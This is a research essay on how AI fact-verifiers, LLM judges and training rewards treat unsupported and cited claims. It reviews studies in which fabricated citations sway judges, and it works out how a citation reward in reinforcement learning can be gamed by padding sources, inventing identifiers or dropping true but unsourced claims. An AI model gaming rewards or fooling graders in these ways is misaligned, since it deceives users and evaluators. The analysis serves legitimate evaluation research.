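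Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also ran a test with 500 claims taken directly from the papers, so all of them were supported. Working from retrieved passages, GPT-5-mini labelled 83.1% of them supported, 9.5% partly supported, 5.1% not determined and 2.3% not supported. When it did not find full support for these claims, it usually chose one of the two middle labels rather than "not supported". The researchers inspected 150 errors from five verifiers by hand. In 83 of them, the verifier had the right passage but did not label the claim fully supported because a detail, such as an exact count, did not appear word for word. In another 54, the verifier never received the passage.

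### How scoring removes the distinction

A verifier may return a careful NEI and still harm a true claim if the next step converts its verdicts into a score. The most influential scores for long answers come from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. Their method splits a generated biography into short statements with one piece of information each, checks every statement against Wikipedia, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports:

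score = supported statements / all statements

Min and colleagues state that this measures support by a chosen source, not truth in general. But the formula has no separate category for statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. They examined 30 unsupported statements from the search engine Perplexity and found that 13 were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. Another seven were what they call page-level contradictions, often cases in which the annotators found no mention of a fact that they expected Wikipedia to include if it were true. Three more were annotators' mistakes, including one about Zamfir Arbore, who did work for the newspaper *Românul*. That fact appears on Wikipedia's page for the newspaper but not on his.

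In 2024 Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, together with a score that also rewards answers for containing enough facts. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted that score in the following form. Let N be the number of claims in an answer, S the number that the search results support, and K the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. Then:

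precision P = S / N

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

Song and colleagues originally separated contradicted claims from inconclusive ones. Human annotators checked 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category. This simplifies the task but makes the category misleading, because the annotators had judged only 9 of its 144 claims (6%) to be contradicted and had found conflicting evidence on 7 more.

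Later work has mostly kept this arrangement. *OpenFActScore* (2025) retains the FActScore formula, and *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of VeriScore, labels claims as supported or unsupported. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports the fraction of claims that are supported, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the F1 formula with GPT-5 as the judge. *Nomad* (2026), a system that writes research reports, is a partial exception. It gives 0.25 points out of 1 to a claim whose cited content can't be retrieved, on the grounds that an unavailable source is not a contradiction. Saeed and Razniewski go further and report the supported, refuted and unverifiable shares separately, as well as precision calculated without the unverifiable claims.

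These choices give different results even for very simple answers. Suppose that three answers each contain eight supported claims and two others, and that K is 10:

| The other two claims | Precision S / N | F1@10 | Refuted share | Unverifiable share | Precision without unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, but nobody recorded them | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| False, and a source contradicts them | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
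| Invented, and no source contradicts them | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The usual scores treat all three answers alike. Reporting the share of contradicted claims separately is a real improvement, but it still doesn't distinguish a true claim that no source records from an invented one that no source contradicts. Excluding unverifiable claims from precision is also easy to abuse, since a model could raise its score by inventing details too obscure for anyone to have contradicted.

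Training a model on the usual scores rewards it for leaving out true but unrecorded claims. If K is 8, the first answer has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1@8 of about 0.89. Deleting its two true but unrecorded claims raises the F1@8 to 1. In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) trained models on a related signal. They treated a sentence as a good example only if a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021 supported every statement in it, so a true sentence about something missing from Wikipedia counted as a bad example. They too note that their label shows whether Wikipedia supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true.

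According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a comparison of methods for making models more accurate, a true claim without retrieved support receives the same label as a false one. How many claims lose points this way depends on the source of evidence. In the paper's tests, checking claims in biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about twenty points for the methods that produce long answers, and it changed the ranking of the methods. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Changing the source of evidence affected the scores more than changing the method did. Search results also change over time, which *HalluLens* (2025) warns makes scores from different dates hard to compare.

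If a thorough search finds no support for a specific claim made by a language model, there is a reasonable case for counting the claim as failed. Almost all of a model's information comes from recorded material, so a claim that appears in no record is likely to be invented. This argument for caution does not apply to a person's claims, because people know many things that they never read. A score designed for chatbot output therefore needs rethinking before anyone uses it on a witness's account.

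### When silence is evidence

Saeed and Razniewski's rule is sound as a definition of "refuted", but silence sometimes tells strongly against a claim. Bayes' rule, from the first section, shows when. Treat "the search found no record" as the evidence. Its likelihood ratio is

P(no record | claim true) / P(no record | claim false)

The denominator is usually close to 1, because most events that never happened have left no records. It falls slightly below 1 because rumours and mistakes can produce a record of something false. Nearly everything therefore depends on the numerator, the chance of finding nothing even though the claim is true. For a search to find a record, somebody must have made one, it must be in the evidence pool, and the search must retrieve it:

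P(no record | claim true) = 1 − (chance that a record exists × chance that it is in the pool × chance that the search finds it)

In the village flood example, suppose that if the water reached the school, there is a 50% chance that somebody wrote about it, a 25% chance that any such report is online, and an 80% chance that the search finds an online report. The chance of finding a report is then 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.10, so the search would find nothing 90% of the time. If the water did not reach the school, suppose the search would find nothing 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. If the verifier starts with odds of 1 to 1, finding nothing changes them to 0.91 to 1, which barely lowers the probability that the water reached the school, from 0.50 to about 0.48.

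A claim about who won a national election is very different. Thousands of people record the result, the records are online, and a search finds them easily. If the chance of finding no record of a true result is 0.001, the ratio is 0.001 / 0.99, or about 0.001, and a probability of 0.50 falls to about 0.001. (In practice, a search about a false result would usually turn up the real winner, so the verifier would have a contradiction as well as a silence.)

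The same claim can move between these extremes when the pool changes. Suppose the verifier can also search the district's flood register, which covers 1987 and lists 90% of the floods that reached a building, and that the search finds 95% of the entries. The chance of finding nothing if the flood happened is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.145. With the same denominator, the ratio is about 0.15, and the probability that the flood happened drops to about 0.13. Finding nothing in a pool of fact-checkers' published verdicts would hardly change that probability, because fact-checkers rarely publish a "true" verdict. Repeating a search also adds little unless the new search could have found a record that the old one would have missed.

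Two of the page-level contradictions in FActScore show why treating every omission the same way works badly. Perplexity wrote that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her Wikipedia page did not mention the film, and the film's page did not mention her. Articles on well-known films usually list the main cast, so the omission is fairly strong evidence against a leading role and weaker evidence against a small one. Perplexity also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities, and his page did not mention any donations. Biographies often leave donations out, so their absence is very weak evidence against the claim. Both statements counted as unsupported and scored zero.

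By the same reasoning, Peerify's "demonstrably absent" makes sense when the verifier has read the whole manuscript. A reported experiment must appear there, so the chance of finding nothing if the claim is true is close to zero. That chance is much higher with only ten passages to search, and the verifier would need some idea of how often its search fails before it could treat an absence as a reason to reject the claim.

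After an empty search, the flood claim is still about as likely to be true as false. A verdict of "not enough information" (NEI) represents that well enough. But a score that counts only supported claims gives the claim zero, the same as if the flood register recorded that the school had stayed dry.

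## How AI graders respond to citations

A resident whose flood claim scored zero might add a citation, such as "Parish Chronicle, 1988, p. 12". A verifier with a search tool can look for the Chronicle. Many graders have no such tool, so they have only the presence of the citation, how it is written, and whether it fits what the model learned in training. Experiments since 2024 show that these cues are enough to change many verdicts, and that a citation can lower a grade as well as raise it.

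### Invented references

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, found that fabricated citations could make LLM judges less accurate, an effect that became known as authority bias. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, measured it with CALM, a framework that tests judges for twelve biases. They had six judges compare pairs of answers, then had another model invent a plausible reference for one answer and asked for the verdict again. Because verdicts can change even when the input doesn't, the researchers also repeated the original question unchanged.

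| Judge | Same verdict, nothing altered | Same verdict, fake citation added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 points |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 point |

The citation test used only 150 pairs, so the two smallest differences could be due to chance. The measure counts every changed verdict, including any in which the judge switched away from the answer with the added citation. Invented web addresses changed fewer verdicts than invented quotations and book references did. Ye and colleagues found that the biases they tested generally had more effect when the two answers were close in quality, which suggests that fake references mainly affect close decisions.

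Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried and failed to exploit authority bias in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. They first appended real references from reputable sources on the general subject of each question, which cut the model's score by 49%. In a second test, they took GPT-4's own answers to the questions, found five to seven references to match each one, and spread these through the text in a formal academic style, which cut the score by 48%. In many cases, the output of the judge, GPT-4o-mini, described the citations as "unnecessary" and listed them as a reason for the lower score.

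By comparison, reversing one important fact in each answer reduced a different model's wins by only 13% with the same judge. However, the percentages may exaggerate the damage from references. A model apparently trained on the same data won only about 4% of its comparisons elsewhere in the paper, so a 49% drop in wins could mean winning only about two fewer comparisons in a hundred.

The two results are compatible because Ye and colleagues added a single reference that looked as if it belonged to the answer, while Feuer and colleagues added many that the answer did not need. The standard instructions for Arena-Hard-Auto call for concise, relevant answers, so a judge following them has good reason to mark down an answer with many unnecessary references. Neither experiment compared a sound citation with no citation on a claim known to be true.

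A more recent test measured whether judges were correct instead of whether their verdicts changed. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. A language model rewrote the wrong answers to include invented studies and scholarly wording. For a question about charging a phone past 100%, the right answer was that nothing in particular happens, while the wrong one read, "In their 2021 paper, Sokolov et al. documented that phones die". The judges had to choose the correct answer without explaining their choice.

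Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B only 51.0%, which is about chance. Yin and colleagues did not run the same questions without citations, so it is unclear how many errors the citations caused. They also made some of the right answers sound casual or unsure, which could have made the models less likely to choose them.

Another of their tests, also using TruthfulQA, helps separate these explanations. The wrong answers sounded certain ("It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously") and had no citations, while the right answers were meant to sound hesitant. The three judges chose the right answer 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% of the time. Hesitant wording therefore cannot explain most of the errors in the citation test. The invented studies, or the academic language around them, probably caused those errors.

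Yin and colleagues then warned the judges about authority bias before they chose an answer. Accuracy rose to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 74.8% for Gemma. Asking a judge to review its own verdict for bias afterwards helped less. Of the 106 questions Claude had got wrong, the advance warning corrected 62 and the review 28. In a typical failure, the reviewing model correctly identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but attributed the judge's choice to the answer's relevance.

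A citation can shift a judge's attention from whether a claim is true to whether somebody made it. In one example, the question asked what link between vaccines and autism Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which *The Lancet* later retracted, had "confirmed". One answer denied any link, with some hesitation, and the other said that Wakefield had documented one. The second answer fairly describes what the fraudulent paper reported, but the link does not exist.

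The warning may have a drawback that this experiment could not reveal. Under the warning, the judge must ignore "the presence or absence of references". That could only help in this test, because every citation belonged to a wrong answer, but a grader with the same instruction would also disregard a correct reference to a well-known study. However, the warning also protects true claims that lack a source, because the judge must not mark an answer down for having no citations.

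### More sources, but not more citations

Invented references are an extreme case. Graders ordinarily compare two answers that both have citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied which kind of referencing they prefer, using two collections of answers to scientific questions. SciArena supplied 12,249 comparisons judged by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA supplied 169 judged by annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them. The human judges could open the cited sources. Hou and colleagues then gave the same pairs, in both orders, to four open models that had no access to the sources: Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma3-27B, Qwen3-30B and Skywork-Critic-70B, a reward model. The instructions told the models to consider "appropriate use of citations", along with relevance, accuracy and clarity.

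The researchers distinguished the number of citations in an answer from their diversity, which they measured by Shannon entropy:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2. If three of its four citations go to the same source, the diversity falls to about 0.81, and if all four do, it is 0. Citing each of four sources three times gives twelve citations but leaves the diversity at 2.

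Longer answers tend to have more citations, and some models write better answers than others, so a simple count of wins would be misleading. Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = Xβ + Zu

P is the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B. X contains the differences between the two answers in citation diversity, citation count, length and content, and β gives the effect of each difference across all comparisons. For SciArena, Zu allows the results to vary by the models that wrote the answers and by question type and subject. The researchers converted the estimates into percentage points, so +5 means that the probability of the judge choosing A rises by five points when the difference in that feature rises by one standard deviation in A's favour.

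| Judge | Diversity, SciArena | Count, SciArena | Diversity, ResearchQA | Count, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | +1.8* | −3.5* | +11.7* | −6.5* |
| Llama | +7.5* | −2.1* | +7.8* | +0.7 |
| Gemma | +5.2* | +1.4 | +8.8* | +1.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2* | −0.4 | +4.4 | −0.7 |
| Skywork | +7.0* | −12.8* | +0.3 | −2.3 |

An asterisk marks an estimate that chance alone would be unlikely to produce (p < 0.05). People preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations. On SciArena, all four models favoured varied sources more strongly than people did, although they could not check whether the sources supported the text. The models disagreed about the number of citations. Skywork strongly preferred fewer citations on SciArena but showed no clear preference on ResearchQA.

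On SciArena, all four models favoured answers with more distinctive content, by 9 to 18 points, and Llama, Gemma and Qwen favoured longer answers by 9 to 11. Citations were not the main influence on the models, and the average age of the cited works had no significant effect on any human or AI judge.

People and models also responded differently to mismatched citations. Some ResearchQA answers had numbered citations with no matching entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cited. Each standard deviation increase in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning among human judges by 10.1 points. The mismatches had no significant effect on any model's judgments, even though finding them requires no access to the sources.

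All these regression results are correlations, as Hou and colleagues emphasise. A judge may prefer an answer with varied sources because it also covers the subject better in ways that the measures of length and content miss. The results also don't show how judges rate an answer without citations, because the SciArena analysis included only pairs in which both answers had at least one.

The researchers also ran a controlled experiment, which provides better evidence of cause. They randomly chose one answer from each ResearchQA pair and altered only its reference list. In separate versions, they changed the publication years to future years or to random wrong years from the past, scrambled the words in the titles, or swapped the web addresses between references.

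Changing the years or titles made every model less likely to choose the altered answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the addresses, which a person would click to check the claim, had a much smaller effect of 2 to 4 points, and it was significant only for Gemma and Skywork. The models could read the years and titles directly, but they could match an address to its paper only if the address contained a clue or they remembered it.

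Wrong past years did more damage than future years with every model, even though a future year is obviously wrong. The models may have remembered some of the papers and recognised the errors, or they may have taken the altered references to be old. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), LLM judges consistently favoured responses labelled 2025 over responses labelled 1950. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. It is also unclear how many references had a year to alter, because Hou and colleagues left age out of their ResearchQA regression, saying that its citations lack dates.

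### When a citation makes a true claim fail

An irrelevant or invented citation may lead a verifier to reject a true claim. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested for this effect using AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts built from 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Half the claims are true and half false, and each half receives real and fabricated citations in equal numbers. In this 2×2 design, a citation of either kind is as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a model that judges only whether the claim is true should make the same number of errors with or without it.

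The researchers compared seven models on a sample of about 15,000 prompts. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each response was a "hallucination". The table gives the share of responses to true claims that Qwen3-8B labeled as hallucinations.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% |
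| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% |

Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in all seven models, and real citations raised it in six. On true general-knowledge claims with a fabricated citation, the error rate reached about 77% for both Llama and Claude Haiku. Khurana and colleagues conclude that every model did worst on true claims with fabricated citations, but in their own figures, Gemma 3 4B (42.2%) and DeepSeek V3.2 (19.4%) had higher error rates on false claims with no citation.

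Increased suspicion fits the results for Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT 5.4 mini better than deference to authority does. Fabricated citations increased these models' errors on true claims and reduced them on false ones, as one would expect if the citations made the models more likely to reject any claim. Khurana and colleagues describe their result as a failure of reasoning under "authority pressure", but a model that deferred to authority should make fewer errors on true claims when a source appears to support them. They themselves suggest "heightened scrutiny" as an explanation for the improvement on false claims. Increased suspicion does not explain the results for Phi-4 Mini or the two Gemma models, where fabricated citations increased errors on both kinds of claim.

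If suspicion is the cause, some unknown part of the reported rise may consist of models correctly objecting to fake references. Suppose a prompt attributes a true fact to an invented 1994 article, and the model replies that it knows of no such article. That is a good response, but the judge, Qwen3-8B, was given the information that the underlying claim was true and had to label the response as a hallucination or not. The paper does not print the judge's instructions or explain how the judge was to treat a response that questioned the citation. Two human annotators labelled a sample of 1,500 responses and agreed with each other about 91% of the time, but both may have counted justified doubt as an error.

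The wording of the prompts adds to the difficulty. Citations in the form "According to [source]..." were among the two most harmful formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author's name and a year was the least harmful format for six. A sentence that begins "According to" is also a statement about the source, so if the source does not exist, the sentence is false in one ordinary sense, even when the fact in it is true.

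Even the real citations in AuthorityBench are poor examples of evidence, because "real" means only that the publication exists. The general-knowledge claims came from Wikipedia, which has no academic citation records of the required kind, so the researchers filled in authors, journals and years from the science, law and medicine collections. A true statement about an actor could therefore be paired with a reference to a medical paper. In the other subjects, half of the citations also came from a different field than the claim. A careful model should object to such references. DeepSeek V3.2's results on legal claims are consistent with this, since its error rate was 7.0% with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from other fields.

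The benchmark shows that attaching a reference to a true claim can change how a model responds to it, but its design does not test genuine, relevant references separately, so it does not show that they would make a model more likely to reject the claim. The risk still matters for people who use AI to prepare their work, because a chatbot that adds an invented citation to a true statement may make that statement more likely to fail the next check.

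### When the grader disbelieves the reference

Grading an answer against a supplied reference should be easier than judging a citation the grader hasn't opened, because the grader can see the evidence. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reference conflicts with the grader's beliefs.

They took questions from four datasets and replaced the correct reference answers with wrong ones. In a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, "Gianluigi Buffon" became either "Jens Lehmann", a plausible alternative, or "Joyce John II", a name drawn at random from other answers. For each question they also wrote one candidate answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The grader then marked both candidates against each reference. A grader that follows its instructions should pass "Joyce John II" when the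 reference is "Joyce John II", however odd that seems. The researchers measured the drop in accuracy:

gap = accuracy with the original references − accuracy with the replaced references

When the reference answers to science exam questions were replaced with random ones, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Plausible replacements caused smaller drops, of 22.0 points for GPT-4o and 13.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. The losses were heaviest when the candidate's answer matched the replacement but the grader rejected it.

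Lee and colleagues traced the problem to the graders' own knowledge. When they replaced a reference with the grader's own answer, the gap almost disappeared. The gap was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, about which a model likely has weaker beliefs.

They conclude that the weakness persists in more capable models, but their results are more encouraging for some of them. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. On the science questions with random replacements, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while the version that reasons before answering lost 13.8. Size alone did not help, but training a model to reason may have. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step had mixed effects. On the science questions, it reduced the gap for plausible replacements from 22.0 to 17.8 points but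 increased the gap for random ones from 48.7 to 66.2. More direct instructions to follow the reference cut the gap for random replacements to 34.1 points, which is still large.

Whether a grader should follow a reference that contradicts what it learned in training depends on the task. A teacher who supplies a marking key needs a grader that applies it, even when the key contains a new fact that the model has not learned or is for a story in which Paris is the capital of Italy. But a fact-checker should reject false sources, and all the replaced references in the main tests were false. A fact-checker does harm when it rejects a true source because the source contradicts the model's training. In 1956, a grader trained on the chromosome count accepted at the time might have rejected Tjio and Levan's correct count of 46.

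The pattern also suggests that such a grader would probably accept whatever reference it was given about the village flood, because it has little information of its own about whether water reached the school. That helps if the reference is a page from the district's flood register, but it misleads the grader if somebody invented the page. A supplied source has the most influence when the grader has the least information to check it against, so the grader is also least able to detect a fake in those cases.

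### Essays and coursework

Students at schools and universities often support an argument with something they have seen or done. No published test appears to have given an AI essay grader the same argument backed once by a citation and once by personal experience. The experiments on question answering do not make this comparison. Yin and colleagues compared cited wrong answers with right answers that mostly gave no evidence, whereas a first-hand account offers some. *The Silent Judge* found that GPT-4o favoured explanations labelled as an expert's, but such a label is not an account of experience.

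A useful test would take equal numbers of true and false claims about things a student could know firsthand, such as the length of the queue at a local clinic. It would present each claim in three versions, one with a citation, one with a specific firsthand account, and one with no support. Researchers could then see whether graders give credit for the strength of the evidence or for its format.

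A grader can be right to lower a mark for missing citations. Coursework is often meant partly to teach students to find and credit published research, and an essay that ignores the research fails at that task even if everything in it is true. But the grader makes an error if it treats citation as a test of truth, for example by marking a correct observation as "unsupported" in a category for factual accuracy.

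### What a citation is worth

The experiments show how graders respond to citations. To decide how they ought to respond, one needs the likelihood ratio of a citation that nobody has opened:

P(the claim has a citation | claim true) / P(the claim has a citation | claim false)

Audits of citation accuracy do not measure this directly. They take claims that already have citations and count how many of the citations are sound. Getting from there to the likelihood ratio requires a second number, the share of all claims that are true, with or without citations. If c is the share of cited claims that are true and b is the share of all claims that are true, Bayes' rule gives

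likelihood ratio = [c / (1 − c)] / [b / (1 − b)]

In Seo and colleagues' audit of search-equipped models, 30.6% of citations distorted their source. As a rough approximation, suppose that a claim is true when its citation is faithful and false when it is not, so that 69.4% of cited claims are true. (This does not always hold, because a faithfully cited source can be wrong, and a claim can be true even if its citation distorts the source.) The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a true claim is to have a citation than a false one. If 50% of all the models' claims are true, the ratio is about 2.3. If 60% are true, it is about 1.5, and a citation is weak evidence for a claim. If 80% are true, it is about 0.57, and a citation counts against the claim, because the models are less reliable when they cite than when they do not.

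The audit's results are therefore consistent with a citation either doubling the odds or nearly halving them. To find out which, an audit would also have to check uncited claims from the same answers.

The value of a citation also depends on which model wrote it. If 60% of each model's claims are true, the distortion rates for GPT-5 (42.3%) and Claude Haiku (12.3%) give likelihood ratios of about 0.9 and 4.8. A grader that does not know which model wrote an answer cannot tell which ratio applies, so it has good reason to give little weight to a citation whose source it has not opened.

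In the flood example, suppose that 10% of true claims about village floods cite a record, and that 1% of false claims do so because of an honest mistake. A citation then has a likelihood ratio of 10, so a reference to the Parish Chronicle that nobody checks raises the probability of the flood from 0.5 to 0.91. Now suppose that people start writing these claims with chatbots that invent references, and the share of false claims with a citation rises to 8% while the share for true claims stays at 10%. The ratio falls to 1.25, and the same unchecked reference raises the probability only to 0.56.

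In both situations, the absence of a citation is very weak evidence about whether the water reached the school. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91, before the chatbots arrive and 0.90 / 0.92, or about 0.98, afterwards. A grader therefore has little reason to take marks off the resident's claim for having no reference.

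## What happens when citations earn reward in training

A grader that wrongly takes a mark off the resident's flood claim makes one score wrong. If the same grader supplies the reward for training another model, the error also affects that model's later answers.

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a verifier scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Even without being told the grader's standard, the model learns to write fewer uncited claims if they lower the score, whether those claims are true or false.

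The reward score in training is only a proxy for what the developers want. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) uses a definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), in which reward hacking occurs when a model scores well on a proxy while doing worse on the objective that the proxy stands for. This can easily happen with citations, because a grader has to check them to distinguish a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced, and checking takes a lot of work.

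### The citation reward in DR Tulu

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) describe a citation reward in *DR Tulu* in enough detail to work through by hand. DR Tulu is an open model with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. At each training step, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini judged them. Most of the guidance came from a rubric, which listed criteria for a good answer to each question. The citation reward was one of three additions to the rubric.

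Each passage that the search tools return has an identifier, and the model cites a passage by attaching its identifier to a claim. To score an answer, a program splits it into claims and calculates three quantities. The first, V, is the fraction of distinct identifiers in the answer that match a retrieved passage, so citing an invented source lowers it. If the answer cites nothing, V is 0.

The second is recall, r, which the program calculates for each claim. If the claim has a citation, the judge reads the cited passages and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If the claim has no citation, the judge gives 0 if it needs one and 1 if it doesn't.

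The third is precision, p, also for each claim. It is 1 if the cited passages are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. An uncited claim gets 1, since it has no irrelevant citation. The program then combines the three:

F(claim) = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if r and p are both 0

citation reward = 0.6 × (average F over all claims) + 0.4 × V

The reward therefore tests attribution, not truth, and penalises factual statements that have no attribution at all.

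Two smaller rewards accompany it. The search reward is the number of searches divided by three, capped at 1. The format reward gives 0.5 for a properly marked final answer, 0.3 for at least one citation and 0.2 for at least one search query. Including a citation therefore earns some reward before any judge has read the source. *DEEPRUBRIC*, which adapts this scheme for another 8-billion-parameter model, gives the weights in the total reward as 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 for format, 0.2 for citations and 0.1 for searching.

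### Leaving out the witness

Suppose the resident asks such a model for a short history of flooding in her village and mentions that she saw water reach the school in 1987. The model writes five claims. Four come from web pages, and each cites a different passage that fully supports it. The fifth is the resident's, which is true but doesn't appear in any passage the search returned.

The fifth claim is a specific statement of fact, so the judge marks it as needing a citation and gives it a recall of 0. The answer's average recall is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. If the model deletes the fifth claim, the average rises to 1.0. The table shows how this affects the full citation reward and includes three other things the model could do.

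| What the model does with the resident's claim | Average F | V | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites an invented identifier | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| States it without a citation | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Cites a real passage that partly supports it | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Makes it too vague to need a citation | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Deletes it | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The formula gives the lowest reward to the worst option, inventing a source, but the second lowest to stating the claim honestly without a citation. The model earns more by citing a page that says the river was high in 1987, if the judge accepts this as partial support. It earns the most by dropping the claim or replacing it with something vague like "flooding has long been a concern".

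Attributing the claim to the resident would probably not help. The judge's instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* list the kinds of sentence that need a citation, including numbers, comparisons and attributions. "A resident recalls that water reached the school" is an attribution, so it needs one. That sentence is the most accurate way to report what the model knows, but the model has no identifier to cite because the resident's message is not among the retrieved passages.

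The difference between 0.88 and 1.00 looks small, and with a weight of 0.2 it changes the total reward by only 0.024. How much this matters depends on the other answers in the group. DR Tulu and DeepRubric both use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same question. In its standard form, the strength of the push towards or away from an answer is

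advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of eight otherwise equally good answers keep the resident's claim and four delete it, those that keep it earn 0.012 less than the average reward and those that delete it earn 0.012 more. The standard deviation is then also 0.012, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the gap were ten times larger. In a real group the answers also differ in other ways, which increases the standard deviation and weakens the effect.

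The rubric could outweigh the citation reward. DeepRubric's rubrics have seven criteria on average, so failing one of average weight lowers the reward by about 0.5 / 7, or 0.07, roughly three times what the model gains by deleting the claim. A criterion requiring residents' memories would therefore keep them in the answer. But DeepRubric writes its factual criteria from retrieved documents, and the instructions for DR Tulu's initial rubrics allow only the supplied search results as evidence, so a fact that no document contains will rarely become a criterion. DR Tulu's later rubrics also draw on the model's own answers, so they could include such a fact.

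Shao and colleagues apply a more lenient standard elsewhere in the same paper. To check their rubrics for factual accuracy, they had a model with a search tool verify the specific statements in them. They told the model not to lower the score for a statement without evidence unless there was evidence that it was false. Under that rule, the resident's claim would not have lowered the answer's score.

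These calculations show what the formula favours, but not that a trained model has learned to leave out witness testimony. The training questions may rarely have included any. A direct test would give the model the same questions before and after training, each containing a first-hand account, and count how often the account appears in the answer.

### Six sources or one

DeepRubric replaces V, the share of valid identifiers, with a more elaborate format score for citations:

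format score = Q × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

Q is the share of identifiers that are valid, multiplied by the share of cited claims that are long enough to be meaningful (at least four words or similar units, and at least 18 characters). d measures how well the citations are spread through the text, with 0.4 for the stretch of text they cover, 0.4 for even spacing and 0.2 for being centred on the middle. n is the number of different valid sources divided by six, capped at 1.

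An answer of full quality (Q = 1) with one valid source cannot score above about 0.79. Its n is 1/6, and its d cannot exceed 0.6 because a single source has only one position in the text and so covers no stretch of it. The highest possible score is therefore 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2/6.

The reward does not depend on the quality of the source. If the district's flood register records the 1987 flood, an answer that relies on the register alone gets at most 0.79. An answer that cites six web pages, all copied from one mistaken article, can get 1.0, because n is the number of identifiers and each copy has its own.

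The rule also makes padding easy. When a claim has several citations, the judge reads the passages joined together, so it may well miss a useless passage beside a good one. A model could raise n from 1/6 to 1 by attaching five spare passages to claims that the register already establishes. The effect on the reward is small, since the format score makes up 0.4 of the citation reward, which makes up 0.2 of the total, so a single-source answer loses about 0.017. But that penalty still consistently favors citing more, whether or not more sources are needed.

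### The case for rewarding citations

Developers have good reason to accept these distortions, because citations make answers checkable. DR Tulu links its claims to short passages, whereas many commercial systems give only a web address, so the reader has to search a whole page for the relevant sentence. Most earlier open research models gave no citations, so readers had to take every claim on trust or research it from scratch.

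The reward also discourages the model from inventing claims. If the model had made up the fifth claim in the example, stating it without a source would have drawn the same penalty as stating the resident's true claim. That penalty is right for most of what a chatbot writes, because a chatbot seldom has a witness's account to report.

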